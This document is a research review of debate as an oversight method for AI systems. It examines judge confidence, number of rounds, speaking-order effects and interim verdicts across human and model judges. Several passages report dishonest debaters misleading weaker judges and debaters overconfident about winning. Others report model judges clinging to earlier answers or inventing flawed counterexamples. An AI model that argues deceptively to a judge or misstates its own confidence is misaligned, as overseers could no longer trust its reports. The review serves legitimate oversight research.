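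That proposal is sensible, but the error counts are weak evidence for it. They cover only mistaken verdicts, so we can't use them to work out how often judges who stopped after one round were right. Many debates may have been easy enough to decide by then. Other causes of error were also more common than stopping early. The honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46% of the mistaken debates, and the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38%. A debate could have several labels, so some debates that the judge ended early may have had other problems too.

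### Confidence with and without an opponent

In 2026, Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people across five conditions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about science and technology for three rounds, in speeches of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, a single copy defended one claim for three rounds while the judge asked questions. Before and after each session, people chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence.

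| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 58.2 → 67.9 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 57.4 → 73.4 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate, as about as many people switched away from the correct answer as switched to it. Debate raised confidence by less, and nearly five people switched to the correct answer for each one who switched away from it. Treated as probabilities, people's confidence ratings were about 17 points too high before the debate and 10 points too high afterwards. In consultancy, they went from 6 points too high to 25 points too high.

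The debate group had more room to improve, since it started at only 41% accuracy. Its final accuracy was about 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, with a standard error of about 8 points, so the final scores alone do not establish that debate is better. The evidence for debate comes mainly from the change within the debate group, which was significant (p = 0.028).

Confidence also rose in a group of judges, most of whom still ended with the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues divided the judges by whether they held a true or a false general belief about the topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Among the 45 debate judges with a false belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% and average confidence from 61 to 70.

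Confident judgments were still more likely to be right. The researchers pooled the judgments people made straight after a debate, including those of people who later discussed it in a group. Overall, 61% of these judgments were right, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 28% of the judgments. A supervisor could use such a threshold to decide which verdicts to accept, but about one in four accepted verdicts would be wrong.

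Discussing a debate in groups made people more confident but not more accurate. After reading a debate, 127 people talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes, with no new speeches from the debaters. Their average confidence had risen from 56 to 66 during the debate, and it rose again to 71 during the discussion. Their accuracy had improved from 52% to 63% during the debate, but it was 62% after the discussion.

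### Model judges

Model judges' confidence behaved differently. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 no instructions about what to believe, it became less accurate after both debate and consultancy. Its average confidence also fell, from 86.0 to 84.7 after debate and from 85.1 to 81.5 after consultancy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debate, but its average confidence changed by less than one point, as did that of the three other commercial models tested in the same way. A plot of these judges' stated confidence would be almost flat whether or not the debate had helped.

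Of those three, Gemini 3 Flash went from 93% to 96% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed. None of these changes was significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Many of the model judges already had the correct answer before the debate, so the debate could lower their accuracy much more than raise it.

When the researchers instructed commercial models to hold a true or false general belief, confidence fell by 1 to 8 points after the debate in every model and every group, including groups that became more accurate. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was assigned a false belief, its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% and its confidence fell from 94 to 88. The drop was warranted, but the model was still extremely confident for a judge that was wrong four times out of five. The instructions may have contributed to this, because they told the model both to answer from the assigned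 point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

Whether confidence rises or falls on a plot therefore doesn't reliably indicate accuracy across humans and models. Rising confidence came with better accuracy in human debates but slightly worse accuracy in human consultancies. Falling confidence came with worse accuracy in Claude Sonnet 4 and better accuracy in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

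### Judges who start with a strong opinion

Rahman and colleagues studied how the judge's initial confidence affects what happens next. Their 68 participants judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. Each session lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

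Debate moved judges' confidence towards the truth by an average of 15.3 percentage points for mainstream judges and 14.6 for sceptical judges. Consultancy moved mainstream judges away from the truth by an average of 12.6 points and sceptical judges towards it by 6.9, though the sceptical result was not statistically significant. Individual debates varied considerably. About 59% of those with mainstream judges and 60% of those with sceptical judges brought the judge closer to the truth.

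The next table groups the sessions by how sure the judge was at the start. The first two percentage columns are shares of the judges who started out right, and the last two are shares of those who started out wrong.

| Initial confidence | Right to wrong, debate | Right to wrong, consultancy | Wrong to right, debate | Wrong to right, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 11.8% | 40.7% | 61.5% | 53.6% |
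| 40–70 | 20.2% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| 70–100 | 13.1% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 41.9% |

At every level of confidence, judges who started out right were more likely to stay right in a debate than in a consultancy, and these differences are statistically significant. Debate and consultancy did not differ significantly in how often judges corrected a mistake, though the most confident judges did so slightly more often in consultancy.

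Debate corrected 62% of the mistakes made by the least confident judges and only 33% of those made by the most confident. Carro and colleagues also found that accuracy rose more among less confident judges, by about 4 points, but that difference could easily be due to chance. If the tendency is real, three rounds may be enough for an undecided judge but too few for one who is sure of a wrong answer.

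Some judges kept a wrong answer and became more confident in it. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by about 20 points in consultancy, where no opponent argues the other side, and by about 10 points in debate.

Rahman and colleagues measured the quality of the final confidence ratings with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate judges did only slightly better than that, at 0.231, and consultancy judges did worse, at 0.335. In both formats, judges were most overconfident when they gave ratings above 80%, similar to what Michael and colleagues had found above 90%.

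The study's conference version adds claims about climate change. Across both topics, Rahman and colleagues report a 4–10% accuracy advantage for debate over consultancy, so the 10-point advantage on COVID-19 claims is at the upper end of that range.

Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues asked judges for a confidence rating between rounds, so their results don't show how confidence changed from round to round or whether the third round was needed.

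### Debaters become more confident too

Debaters' confidence has been easier to follow from round to round. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Prasad and Nguyen staged 60 policy debates between ten language models. After each of three rounds, each debater privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The average rose from 73 to 78 to 83.

These ratings can't all be justified. Only one side can win, so the two debaters' chances should add up to 100%, and the average should be 50% in every round. By the last round, the average was 33 points too high. In 62% of the debates, each debater put their own chance of winning above 75%.

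Differences in ability between the models don't explain the increase. When a model debated a copy of itself, its average confidence still rose from 64% to 75%. Even when the researchers told the models that the odds were 50%, their confidence rose from 50% to 57%.

A judge's confidence can rise for good reason, because the judge may be learning which of the two answers is correct. But when both debaters become more confident, at least one of them must be mistaken, so their confidence ratings are a poor guide to whether the debate has settled the question. Michael and colleagues found a related problem in a pilot with human debaters, where each debate continued until both debaters agreed to end it. Debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who had not read the story. They let the judge decide when to end the debate instead.

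## Do longer debates make the judge more accurate?

At least five studies have compared shorter and longer debates on the same questions, and none found that extra rounds made judges significantly more accurate. Accuracy usually stayed about the same, and in one study it fell for the weaker judges. This is surprising because the case for debate depends on debaters refuting each other, and extra rounds give them more chances to do so. Rebuttals may be of little use to judges, but it's also possible that the debaters wrote poor ones, that the judges didn't need them, or that the benefits and harms of longer debates cancelled out.

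### People who could look at the story

The earliest comparison followed a study that had no rebuttals. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong answer to QuALITY questions. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story. The 194 judges, who were workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds per question and could search the whole story during that time.

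The judges rotated through three conditions. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and quotations, and 71.7% with the story, quotations and arguments. Quotations made the judges more accurate, but adding arguments did not improve their accuracy further. Some judges said in a survey afterwards that they had ignored the arguments, and their accuracy was about the same as that of the judges who had read them.

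Parrish and colleagues suspected that one round was too short. The writers of the two arguments had worked independently, so neither argument pointed out the other's flaws.

In the two-round study, Parrish and colleagues therefore hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group. They gave a verdict after each round and could look at the story both times. For comparison, they also gave two verdicts on questions where they saw quotations but no arguments.

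When judges saw arguments, 72.8% of their first verdicts and 72.2% of their second were correct, compared with 74.8% both times when they saw none. The researchers then changed the payments so that judges would abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Correct verdicts rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after the counter-arguments, but they also rose from 63.3% to 66.7% when judges saw no arguments, so most of the improvement probably came from a second look at the material. The counter-arguments had no significant effect under either payment scheme.

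Poor writing doesn't seem to explain why the second round didn't make judges more accurate. The researchers rated all the arguments about four of the stories. Of the counter-arguments, 90% of those for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the other side. On a ten-point scale, opening arguments scored 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, while counter-arguments scored 7.9 and 7.1, so the honest side had a slightly bigger advantage in the second round.

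Michael and colleagues later found that debate did help human judges, and thought their debates had worked better because they were longer, more flexible and more interactive. Length is not a convincing explanation, since their human debates lasted only 2.7 rounds on average. Interaction doesn't seem essential either. In the three-round debates of Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting the judges ask questions made no clear difference.

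The judges' access to the story is a more plausible explanation. A judge who can search the text needs less help finding evidence, and Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens when the judge can see the passage. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both hid the story, but neither group assigned human judges to shorter and longer debates, so we don't know whether people who depend entirely on the debaters would benefit from more rounds.

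### Up to six rounds with model judges

Khan and colleagues tested the widest range of lengths. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated 400 QuALITY questions for up to six rounds, and several models that couldn't read the story acted as judges. For each speech, the debater wrote 16 versions, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive one.

Weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate, and model judges did best after one or two rounds.

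In the main experiments, model judges were right 75.6% of the time after three rounds of debate and 92.5% of the time when they could read the story themselves, so they had plenty of room to improve. However, a real gain of 2 or 3 points would be hard to tell from chance, because an accuracy of 75% on 400 questions has a standard error of about 2 points.

In consultancy, by contrast, judges became more accurate with extra rounds. This happened because both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive, but the dishonest ones did so to a greater degree. The judge could question the consultant between speeches, so extra rounds also meant more questions. Khan and colleagues think asking questions made the judge less inclined to agree with whatever the consultant said.

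To explain why debate didn't improve in the same way, Khan and colleagues suggest that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive to model judges as the rounds continue. Another of their results seems to contradict this. When GPT-4-Turbo chose among the 16 versions of a speech, it estimated how likely each one was to persuade the judge. These estimates fell from round to round for the dishonest debater and rose for the honest one.

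The proposed explanation therefore appears to be wrong for GPT-4-Turbo. The model's accuracy could stay the same if the honest side only made it more confident in verdicts that were already right. The explanation could still be right for GPT-3.5-Turbo, because GPT-4-Turbo's ratings don't show how a weaker model responds to the same speeches.

Khan and colleagues also mention that weaker judges may be unable to reason well about a long exchange, and that honest debaters often chose poor quotations. In their human trials, the honest debater had used evidence badly in 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, sometimes by repeating old quotations instead of finding new ones. Repetition could explain why later rounds didn't help, but not why GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse, so something in those rounds must have misled or confused it.

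### One round against two or three

Arnesen and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate QuALITY questions. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, was equally accurate after one round and after two on 433 test questions.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a separate model for one-round debates, so the debaters differed slightly between the two conditions. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a judge stopped a two-round debate halfway.

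Replies seem to have made little difference to this judge's accuracy. It was right in 77% of two-round debates and 75% of double consultancies, where the advisers can't answer each other. The two-point gap may have another cause, because even in one-round sessions, where nobody can reply, the judge was often more accurate with models trained for debate than with models trained for consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the debaters failed to refute each other meaningfully or the judge didn't benefit from the refutations.

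In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared one round with three and found that the number of rounds had no significant effect on the judge's accuracy in either debate or consultancy. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks involved a text hidden from the judge, and the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, had no hidden text. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

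The debaters had clear instructions to use the later rounds for rebuttals. In round two, they listed the biggest flaws in their opponent's argument before writing, and in round three, they listed the opponent's criticisms and planned a reply. Kenton and colleagues consider the lack of improvement a mildly bad sign for debate, but think debaters trained for the task might learn to use extra rounds better.

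For QuALITY, they suggest that the judge can often answer the question straight after the opening statements. If one sentence in the story answers the question, the honest debater can quote it immediately, and a rebuttal can add little. That wouldn't explain the result on mathematics or logic problems, which have no text to quote. The samples are also too small to rule out modest effects on individual tasks. With 128 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of almost 4 points.

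### Taking the rebuttals away

Elasky and colleagues tested the value of rebuttals more directly. In their debates, two copies of the same model act as proposer and critic. In the full version, the critic gives its opening opinion of the proposer's solution, and then the two exchange two rounds of simultaneous speeches. In the short version, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's opening. Both versions use the same solution, so the proposer doesn't start with a better answer in one of them.

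The debates covered 976 competitive programming problems, in which a correct program has to pass hidden tests, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a pattern from example grids and has to produce the exact grid that comes next. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution but was less capable than the debaters. For example, the debater Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solves 12.5%.

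The researchers tested five pairings of debater and judge, using consultancy without assigned answers as the baseline. Debate improved the judge's macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, in three pairings:

- by 14.0 points when Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B on programming problems
- by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro on puzzles
- by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6 on puzzles

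Accuracy did not improve significantly in the other two pairings, both on programming problems. It rose 1.4 points when gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B and fell 0.2 points when Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3.5-35B.

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases, and macro-F1 didn't differ significantly. For the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 was 0.846 without rebuttals and 0.833 with them. If 94% of verdicts are the same, accuracy can differ by at most 6 points, and only if the changes all corrected errors or all introduced them. Some of the changes may also be random.

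When the verdict did change, the change was sometimes for the worse. Elasky and colleagues examined debates from the larger Qwen pairing in which the proposer and critic agreed that the solution was correct. In some, the judge accepted the solution in the short version but rejected it in the full version. The judge tended to invent a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake, and trust it over both debaters.

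The researchers suspected that the difference came from the judge's instructions, which told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example of its own. With simpler instructions, macro-F1 was 0.847 for both versions, so removing the sceptical instructions didn't reveal any benefit from the rebuttals. The result also doesn't prove that the rebuttals had been doing harm, because the original difference was small enough that it could have been chance.

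### Why one critique was enough

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". The critic has to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge can, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The critic's advantage was measured by comparing the macro-F1 of the critic's opinions with that of a judge who sees only the solution. The critic scored clearly higher than the judge in the three pairings where debate helped, slightly lower in the gpt-oss pairing, and only 0.7 points higher in the smaller Qwen pairing.

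A critic can't help the judge much if the judge is just as good at checking solutions, even when the critic is better at checking solutions than at writing them. The debater models were better at checking in all five pairings, solving 60–74% of the problems but classifying 76–91% of solutions correctly.

Suppose a judge can correctly classify 70 of 100 solutions and a critic can correctly classify 85. If the judge always adopts the critic's opinion, it gets 85 right after a single critique. More speeches will help only if they expose some of the critic's 15 mistakes. If the critic can also correctly classify only 70, a judge that always adopts its opinion gets 70 right however long the debate lasts.

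The real judges behaved much like the one in this example. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges' macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, both with and without rebuttals. The judges had therefore gained nearly all they could from the critic before the rebuttals began.

The critic's typical mistakes were also difficult to correct. It rarely invented a flaw in a good solution and more often approved a bad one. When it approves a bad solution, both debaters defend the same wrong answer. They can't change sides, so the judge never hears the opposing case, even in ten rounds. This limits how far the result applies to debates with assigned sides, in which someone always argues against the wrong answer.

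The type of problem also matters, since rebuttals may be more useful when the judge can't check the first objection alone. If a critic of a computer program names an input for which it gives the wrong output, the judge can work through that input, and the proposer can say little to change the result. A misleading quotation from a hidden story, such as Maren's line about the dark, is harder for the judge to assess.

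To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers reviewed samples of the reasoning behind correct verdicts. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge did its own checking in 91–100% of the reviewed debates. The weaker judges checked less often when a critic took part. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 82% in full consultancies and 31% in full debates, and for Qwen3-4B it was 67% and 53%.

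The rates for these two judges were even lower in the short debates, at 16% and 25%, so rebuttals may have led them to check more. Each rate has a margin of error of about 10 to 13 points, and the evidence for this is stronger for Qwen3-4B than for gpt-oss-20B. Any extra checking produced no significant gain over consultancy, perhaps because the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors.

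A stronger judge did not make the rebuttals more useful either. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805. In debate, it rose only from 0.833 to 0.837 with rebuttals and from 0.846 to 0.847 without them. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge could find more of the errors alone.

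This account fits all five pairings, but there are only five, and Elasky and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a good critic faces a judge who doesn't check, or when a careful judge hears a poor critic.

### Discussion without a judge

Extra rounds did improve accuracy in a different kind of debate, in which the models discuss a question and may change their own answers. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) studied groups in which two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model spoke one after another. The groups had no separate judge and decided their answers by majority vote.

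In a pilot with 50 graduate-level science questions and several combinations of models, most of the improvement came between rounds 1 and 4, and there was little afterwards. The share of questions on which all three models agreed followed a similar pattern. Xu and colleagues therefore used four rounds in their main experiments.

This result measures how long models take to agree on an answer, not how many speeches a judge needs. The models have no assigned sides, and each can correct itself after reading the others. They can also agree on a wrong answer. In one example, the stronger model was correct when it worked alone, but it switched immediately after two weaker models chose the wrong answer. All three kept that answer until the end, and more rounds didn't help because no model was still defending the correct one.

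### What else changes when a debate gets longer

A second round adds rebuttals, gives the judge more to read and, if the text is hidden from the judge, may reveal new quotations. Any of these could cause a change in accuracy.

Debates with more rounds can contain many more words. Khan and colleagues limited speeches to 150 words in their main experiments, so one round has up to 300 words and six rounds have up to 1,800. If GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble following the long transcripts, it might have had just as much trouble with the same amount of text in a single round. Researchers could test this by comparing one round of 450-word speeches with three rounds of 150-word speeches. Both sides would need equal word limits because model judges tend to prefer longer arguments.

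Giving the judge more text doesn't reliably help if there is no opponent. Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that solved the problem independently and defended its own answer. Macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen judge, which was not a significant change (p = 0.24), and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

The effect of new quotations is harder to separate from the effect of rebuttals. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues, a second speech could both quote a new passage from the story and answer the opponent. The new evidence might have helped the judge while dishonest rebuttals did harm, leaving accuracy about the same. Researchers could test this by banning new quotations after the first round. Tasks with no text hidden from the judge avoid the problem, and on those tasks neither Elasky and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues found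 a significant benefit from extra speeches.

The conclusion can also depend on how strong the judge is. If Khan and colleagues had used only GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, their results would have suggested that long debates reduce accuracy, while with only GPT-4-Turbo, length would have seemed not to matter. Results from a single judge can't show which pattern is typical, particularly because these models are all old now.

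Accuracy can also stay stable while verdicts change, if about as many become correct as become incorrect. Elasky and colleagues compared individual verdicts, so they can rule out large offsetting changes in three pairings. The accuracy results from Khan and colleagues, Arnesen and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues don't show how many verdicts changed in each direction.

The table below compares the experiments. The one-round study by Parrish and colleagues compares one round of arguments with no arguments, and the study by Xu and colleagues has no judge.

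| Study | Judge | Questions | Lengths compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 people who could search the story | QuALITY | No arguments or 1 round | 73.3% without arguments, 71.7% with them (largest group of questions) |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 people who could search the story | QuALITY | 1 or 2 rounds | 72.8% → 72.2%, or 60.6% → 64.7% when payments encouraged abstaining; neither significant |
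| Khan and colleagues, debate | GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and others | 400 from QuALITY | 1 to 6 rounds | Weaker judges got worse after round 2; GPT-4-Turbo held steady |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Model judges that asked questions | 400 from QuALITY | 1 to 6 rounds | Accuracy rose |
| Arnesen and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts | 433 from QuALITY | 1 or 2 rounds, with separately trained debaters | Equal accuracy |
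| Kenton and colleagues | Models from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 128 from each of 9 tasks | 1 or 3 rounds | No significant effect |
| Elasky and colleagues, pairings where debate helped | Qwen3.5-35B, Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.5 | 976 programming problems or 120 puzzles | Critic's opening, with or without 2 more rounds | Same verdict in 94–99% of cases |
| Elasky and colleagues, other pairings | gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3-4B | Up to 976 programming problems | Critic's opening, with or without 2 more rounds | No significant benefit from debate at either length |
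| Xu and colleagues | None; majority vote of three models | 50 science questions | Successive rounds of discussion | Accuracy rose until about round 4, then levelled off |

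## Does speaking order, or asking the judge after every turn, change the verdict?

Two judges can read the same speeches and disagree because they read them in a different order, or because one of them had to give an opinion halfway through. A primacy effect occurs when early evidence influences the final judgment more than equally strong later evidence, and a recency effect is the reverse. Psychologists studied both effects long before AI debate, mostly with jurors, doctors and auditors.

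### A model in which the last word counts for more

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) describes how people revise an opinion as evidence arrives. In step-by-step judging, they adjust their belief after each item. Let S be the current belief in a claim and s the strength of the new item, both between 0 and 1. In the model's simplest form, favourable evidence moves the belief to

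S + (1 − S)s

and unfavourable evidence moves it to

S − S·s.

Suppose a judge starts with a belief of .50 and hears a favourable speech of strength .6. The belief rises to .50 + .50 × .6 = .80. An unfavourable speech of the same strength then lowers it by .80 × .6 = .48, to .32. In the reverse order, the belief falls to .20 and then rises to .20 + .80 × .6 = .68. The judge sides with whoever spoke last, even though the speeches are the same in both orders.

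Under Bayes' rule, the two speeches cancel out. Evidence that takes a judge from .50 to .80 multiplies the odds by four, and equally strong evidence on the other side divides them by four.

| Order | Belief-adjustment model | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, then unfavourable | .50 → .80 → .32 | .50 → .80 → .50 |
| Unfavourable, then favourable | .50 → .20 → .68 | .50 → .20 → .50 |

*Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) calls the cause of this difference a contrast or surprise effect. The higher the judge's current belief, the more an unfavourable item lowers it and the less a favourable one raises it. If two opposing speeches have strengths p and q, the judge's final belief differs by exactly p × q between the two orders, whatever the initial belief. The gap is .36 when both strengths are .6, and .09 when both are .3. When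 both speeches favour the same side, their order makes no difference.

More rounds would not remove the effect. If speeches of strength .6 keep alternating, the belief soon swings between about .71 after each favourable speech and .29 after each unfavourable one, so the last speaker wins however long the debate is.

In end-of-sequence judging, people combine the evidence and adjust their belief once. Hogarth and Einhorn expected a primacy effect if the items are few and simple, because the first item tends to become the starting point and the rest are combined into a single adjustment. But they expected people to update step by step when the items are complicated, even if they are asked for an opinion only at the end. A debate of four or six speeches is short and complicated, so the model predicts a recency effect in single-shot judging as well. They expected new items to lose influence only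 in long series, where this favours the early evidence.

According to *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating and real-world beliefs*, people who give too little weight to their previous belief should also show a recency effect. If a judge halves the previous log-odds before adding each new item, the two speeches in the table lead to .33 in one order and .67 in the other. Unlike the belief-adjustment model, this account predicts an order effect even when all the evidence favours one side, as long as some items are stronger than others.

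### Do people judge this way?

The experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) supported the model's main predictions. People showed a recency effect when the evidence conflicted, and the effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value. The recency effect persisted after training.

In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in Poland in which 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training read summaries of six real criminal cases. Half of each summary suggested guilt and the other half innocence, and the researchers varied which half came first. Participants rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

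All four groups gave more weight to the second half. Ratings of guilt were higher when the incriminating half came last, by .21 among lay participants, .14 among judges, .12 among prosecutors and .08 among attorneys. The differences between the groups weren't significant (p = 0.073), so we can't conclude from this study that legal experience reduces the effect. Participants read the booklets at home, where nobody could check that they followed the order, but a supervised follow-up with psychology students also showed a recency effect.

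These effects are much smaller than the .36 in the worked example, and other studies found even smaller ones. In an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues (2002), reviewed by Wojciechowski and colleagues, mock jurors put the probability of guilt at .72 when a weak defence followed a strong prosecution and at .75 when the defence came first. Some of the other studies in the review found primacy effects, and one on medical decisions found no order effect.

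Researchers also disagree about which way of judging favours which effect. Hogarth and Einhorn's review of earlier experiments linked step-by-step judging to recency. But according to Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006), Hastie and Park (1986) argued that judgments people form as the evidence arrives tend to show primacy, while judgments from memory tend to show recency. It is therefore reasonable to expect recency from human judges of short debates, but its size has to be measured for each set-up.

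### Does an interim verdict change the final one?

Wojciechowski and colleagues also had participants rate the suspect's guilt halfway through three of the six cases, as well as at the end. This interim rating moved the final rating further towards the side favoured by the second half of the evidence (p = 0.004). For example, people who had just rated a suspect as probably guilty gave lower final guilt ratings after the exonerating half than people who had read the same text without rating it.

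In Bayesian updating, being asked for a belief gives no reason to change it. Wojciechowski and colleagues took their prediction from quantum models of judgment, which use the mathematics of quantum physics but are not theories of physical processes in the brain. In these models, giving an answer changes the person's state of mind, so they start from a different state when they consider the next piece of evidence. Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011) set out the approach in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*.

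Other experiments in the review found that early answers made people more stubborn. Yearsley and Pothos (2016) found that people who gave more interim judgments about a hypothetical crime were less likely to abandon their initial belief. Carlson and Russo (2001) found that mock jurors with a tentative verdict interpreted new evidence as supporting it.

An interim verdict could therefore make a judge overreact to a rebuttal or ignore it. The debate experiments with human judges can't show which is more common, because Parrish and colleagues, Michael and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues each questioned all the judges in a condition on the same schedule.

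### A model judge that takes notes on each speech

*Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) compared reading a whole debate at once with analysing it speech by speech. Its system, also called Debatrix, uses GPT-3.5-Turbo to analyse each speech, reading its own earlier analyses instead of the earlier speeches. At the end, it picks a winner from all the analyses. It also makes separate passes for qualities such as argument, sources and language.

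The researchers tested the system on 100 written debates from the website DebateArt, where users vote for the winner, and on 22 university competition debates, where there are four teams and the second pair speaks after the first. For DebateArt, the table shows the typical distance (root mean square error) between the system's verdict and the users' verdict, on a scale where the two sides are 100 points apart and a tie is in the middle.

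| Judge | How it reads the debate | Error on DebateArt | Correct on competition debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | All at once | 51.2 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Speech by speech | 48.7 | 30% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | All at once, separate passes | 45.0 | 12% |
| Debatrix | Speech by speech, separate passes | 41.8 | 52% |
| GPT-4 | All at once | 46.6 | 35% |

On DebateArt, reading speech by speech reduced the judge's error by 2 to 3 points, a modest improvement given that calling every debate a tie would give an error of 48.2. Another version also read speech by speech but reread the original text of earlier speeches instead of its own notes. Its error was 44.0, so the notes may have helped more than reading speech by speech did.

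The competition results are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5-Turbo could hold only about 16,000 tokens, and the average debate had about 15,000, so it usually failed to finish when it read everything at once. The 52% is also only nine points above random guessing, which would be right 43% of the time because most of these debates had two winning teams and naming either one counted as correct. Always choosing the team that spoke second would be right 73% of the time.

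GPT-4 had enough room for the whole transcript, but it did worse than random guessing because it favoured late speakers. In 66 trials, it always chose one of the two teams from the second half of the debate, and it chose the team with the final speech 56 times. That team had won only 6 of the 22 debates. Liang and colleagues suspect that the last speaker seems more convincing because nobody gets to reply. Debatrix, which reads the debate speech by speech, chose the last team in 17 of 66 trials, but it runs on a different model, so the experiment doesn't show that reading this way would remove GPT-4's preference.

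All of these verdicts are about who debated better. Neither the website's users nor the competition judges had to decide which side was telling the truth, so Debatrix doesn't show that taking notes helps a judge reach the correct answer.

### Clinging to an earlier answer, or dropping it too fast

A continuing judge can see its earlier answers. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, seeing its first answer made Gemma 3 12B more likely to keep it. When advice presented as another model's contradicted that answer, Gemma switched in 85% of trials if the answer was hidden and in 39% if it was visible. With the answer visible and no advice, it never switched, and its confidence was 21 percentage points too high on average.

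The model also overreacted to disagreement. Each piece of advice came with a stated accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how much it should have changed the model's confidence. Suppose the model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 63%. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice on average changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have. In this example, that would lower its confidence to about 37% and reverse its answer. Supporting advice changed its confidence only about 1.1 times as much as it should have. GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies.

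In a further test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes showed it a wrong answer as if it were its own. It changed 74.5% of these false answers, compared with 8.8% of its real ones, so it wasn't simply copying its earlier answer. A visible answer has less influence when the model can easily detect that it is wrong, which a judge who can't read the hidden story can't easily do.

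These findings suggest that a continuing judge may resist a sound rebuttal, while a fresh judge may give too much weight to the latest objection. The percentages themselves don't carry over to debate, because the advice was an answer without reasons from one adviser, whereas each round of a debate gives the judge arguments for both sides.

### When information arrives in pieces

Models can also do worse because they receive a task over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions into short pieces and revealed at most one per message. The tasks included writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents. Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at once. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original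 performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

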